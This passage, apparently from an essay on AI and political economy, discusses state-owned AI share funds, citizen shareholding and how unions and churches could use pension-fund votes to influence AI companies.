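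A national fund that owned shares in AI companies would carry the same risk. In Wossnig's simulations, governments built up such funds when they taxed enough to run a surplus. Such a fund could spread the gains from AI widely, but if ministers controlled it, the state would own the source of its income, much as Gulf rulers do.

Giving people their own shares would make them more independent if the government could not easily take the shares back. It would also let them support organisations the government disliked, as Iran's merchants and believers supported the oil strikers. But poorer people might soon sell their shares unless the law prevented it, and scattered owners would struggle to influence a company.

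Unions and churches could help with that last problem because many already have pension funds that own shares. They can propose resolutions at company meetings and vote together, for example against replacing staff with AI. Their holdings in any one company are usually small, and outside fund managers often cast the votes. For shared ownership to give them bargaining power, members would need the right to direct those votes.
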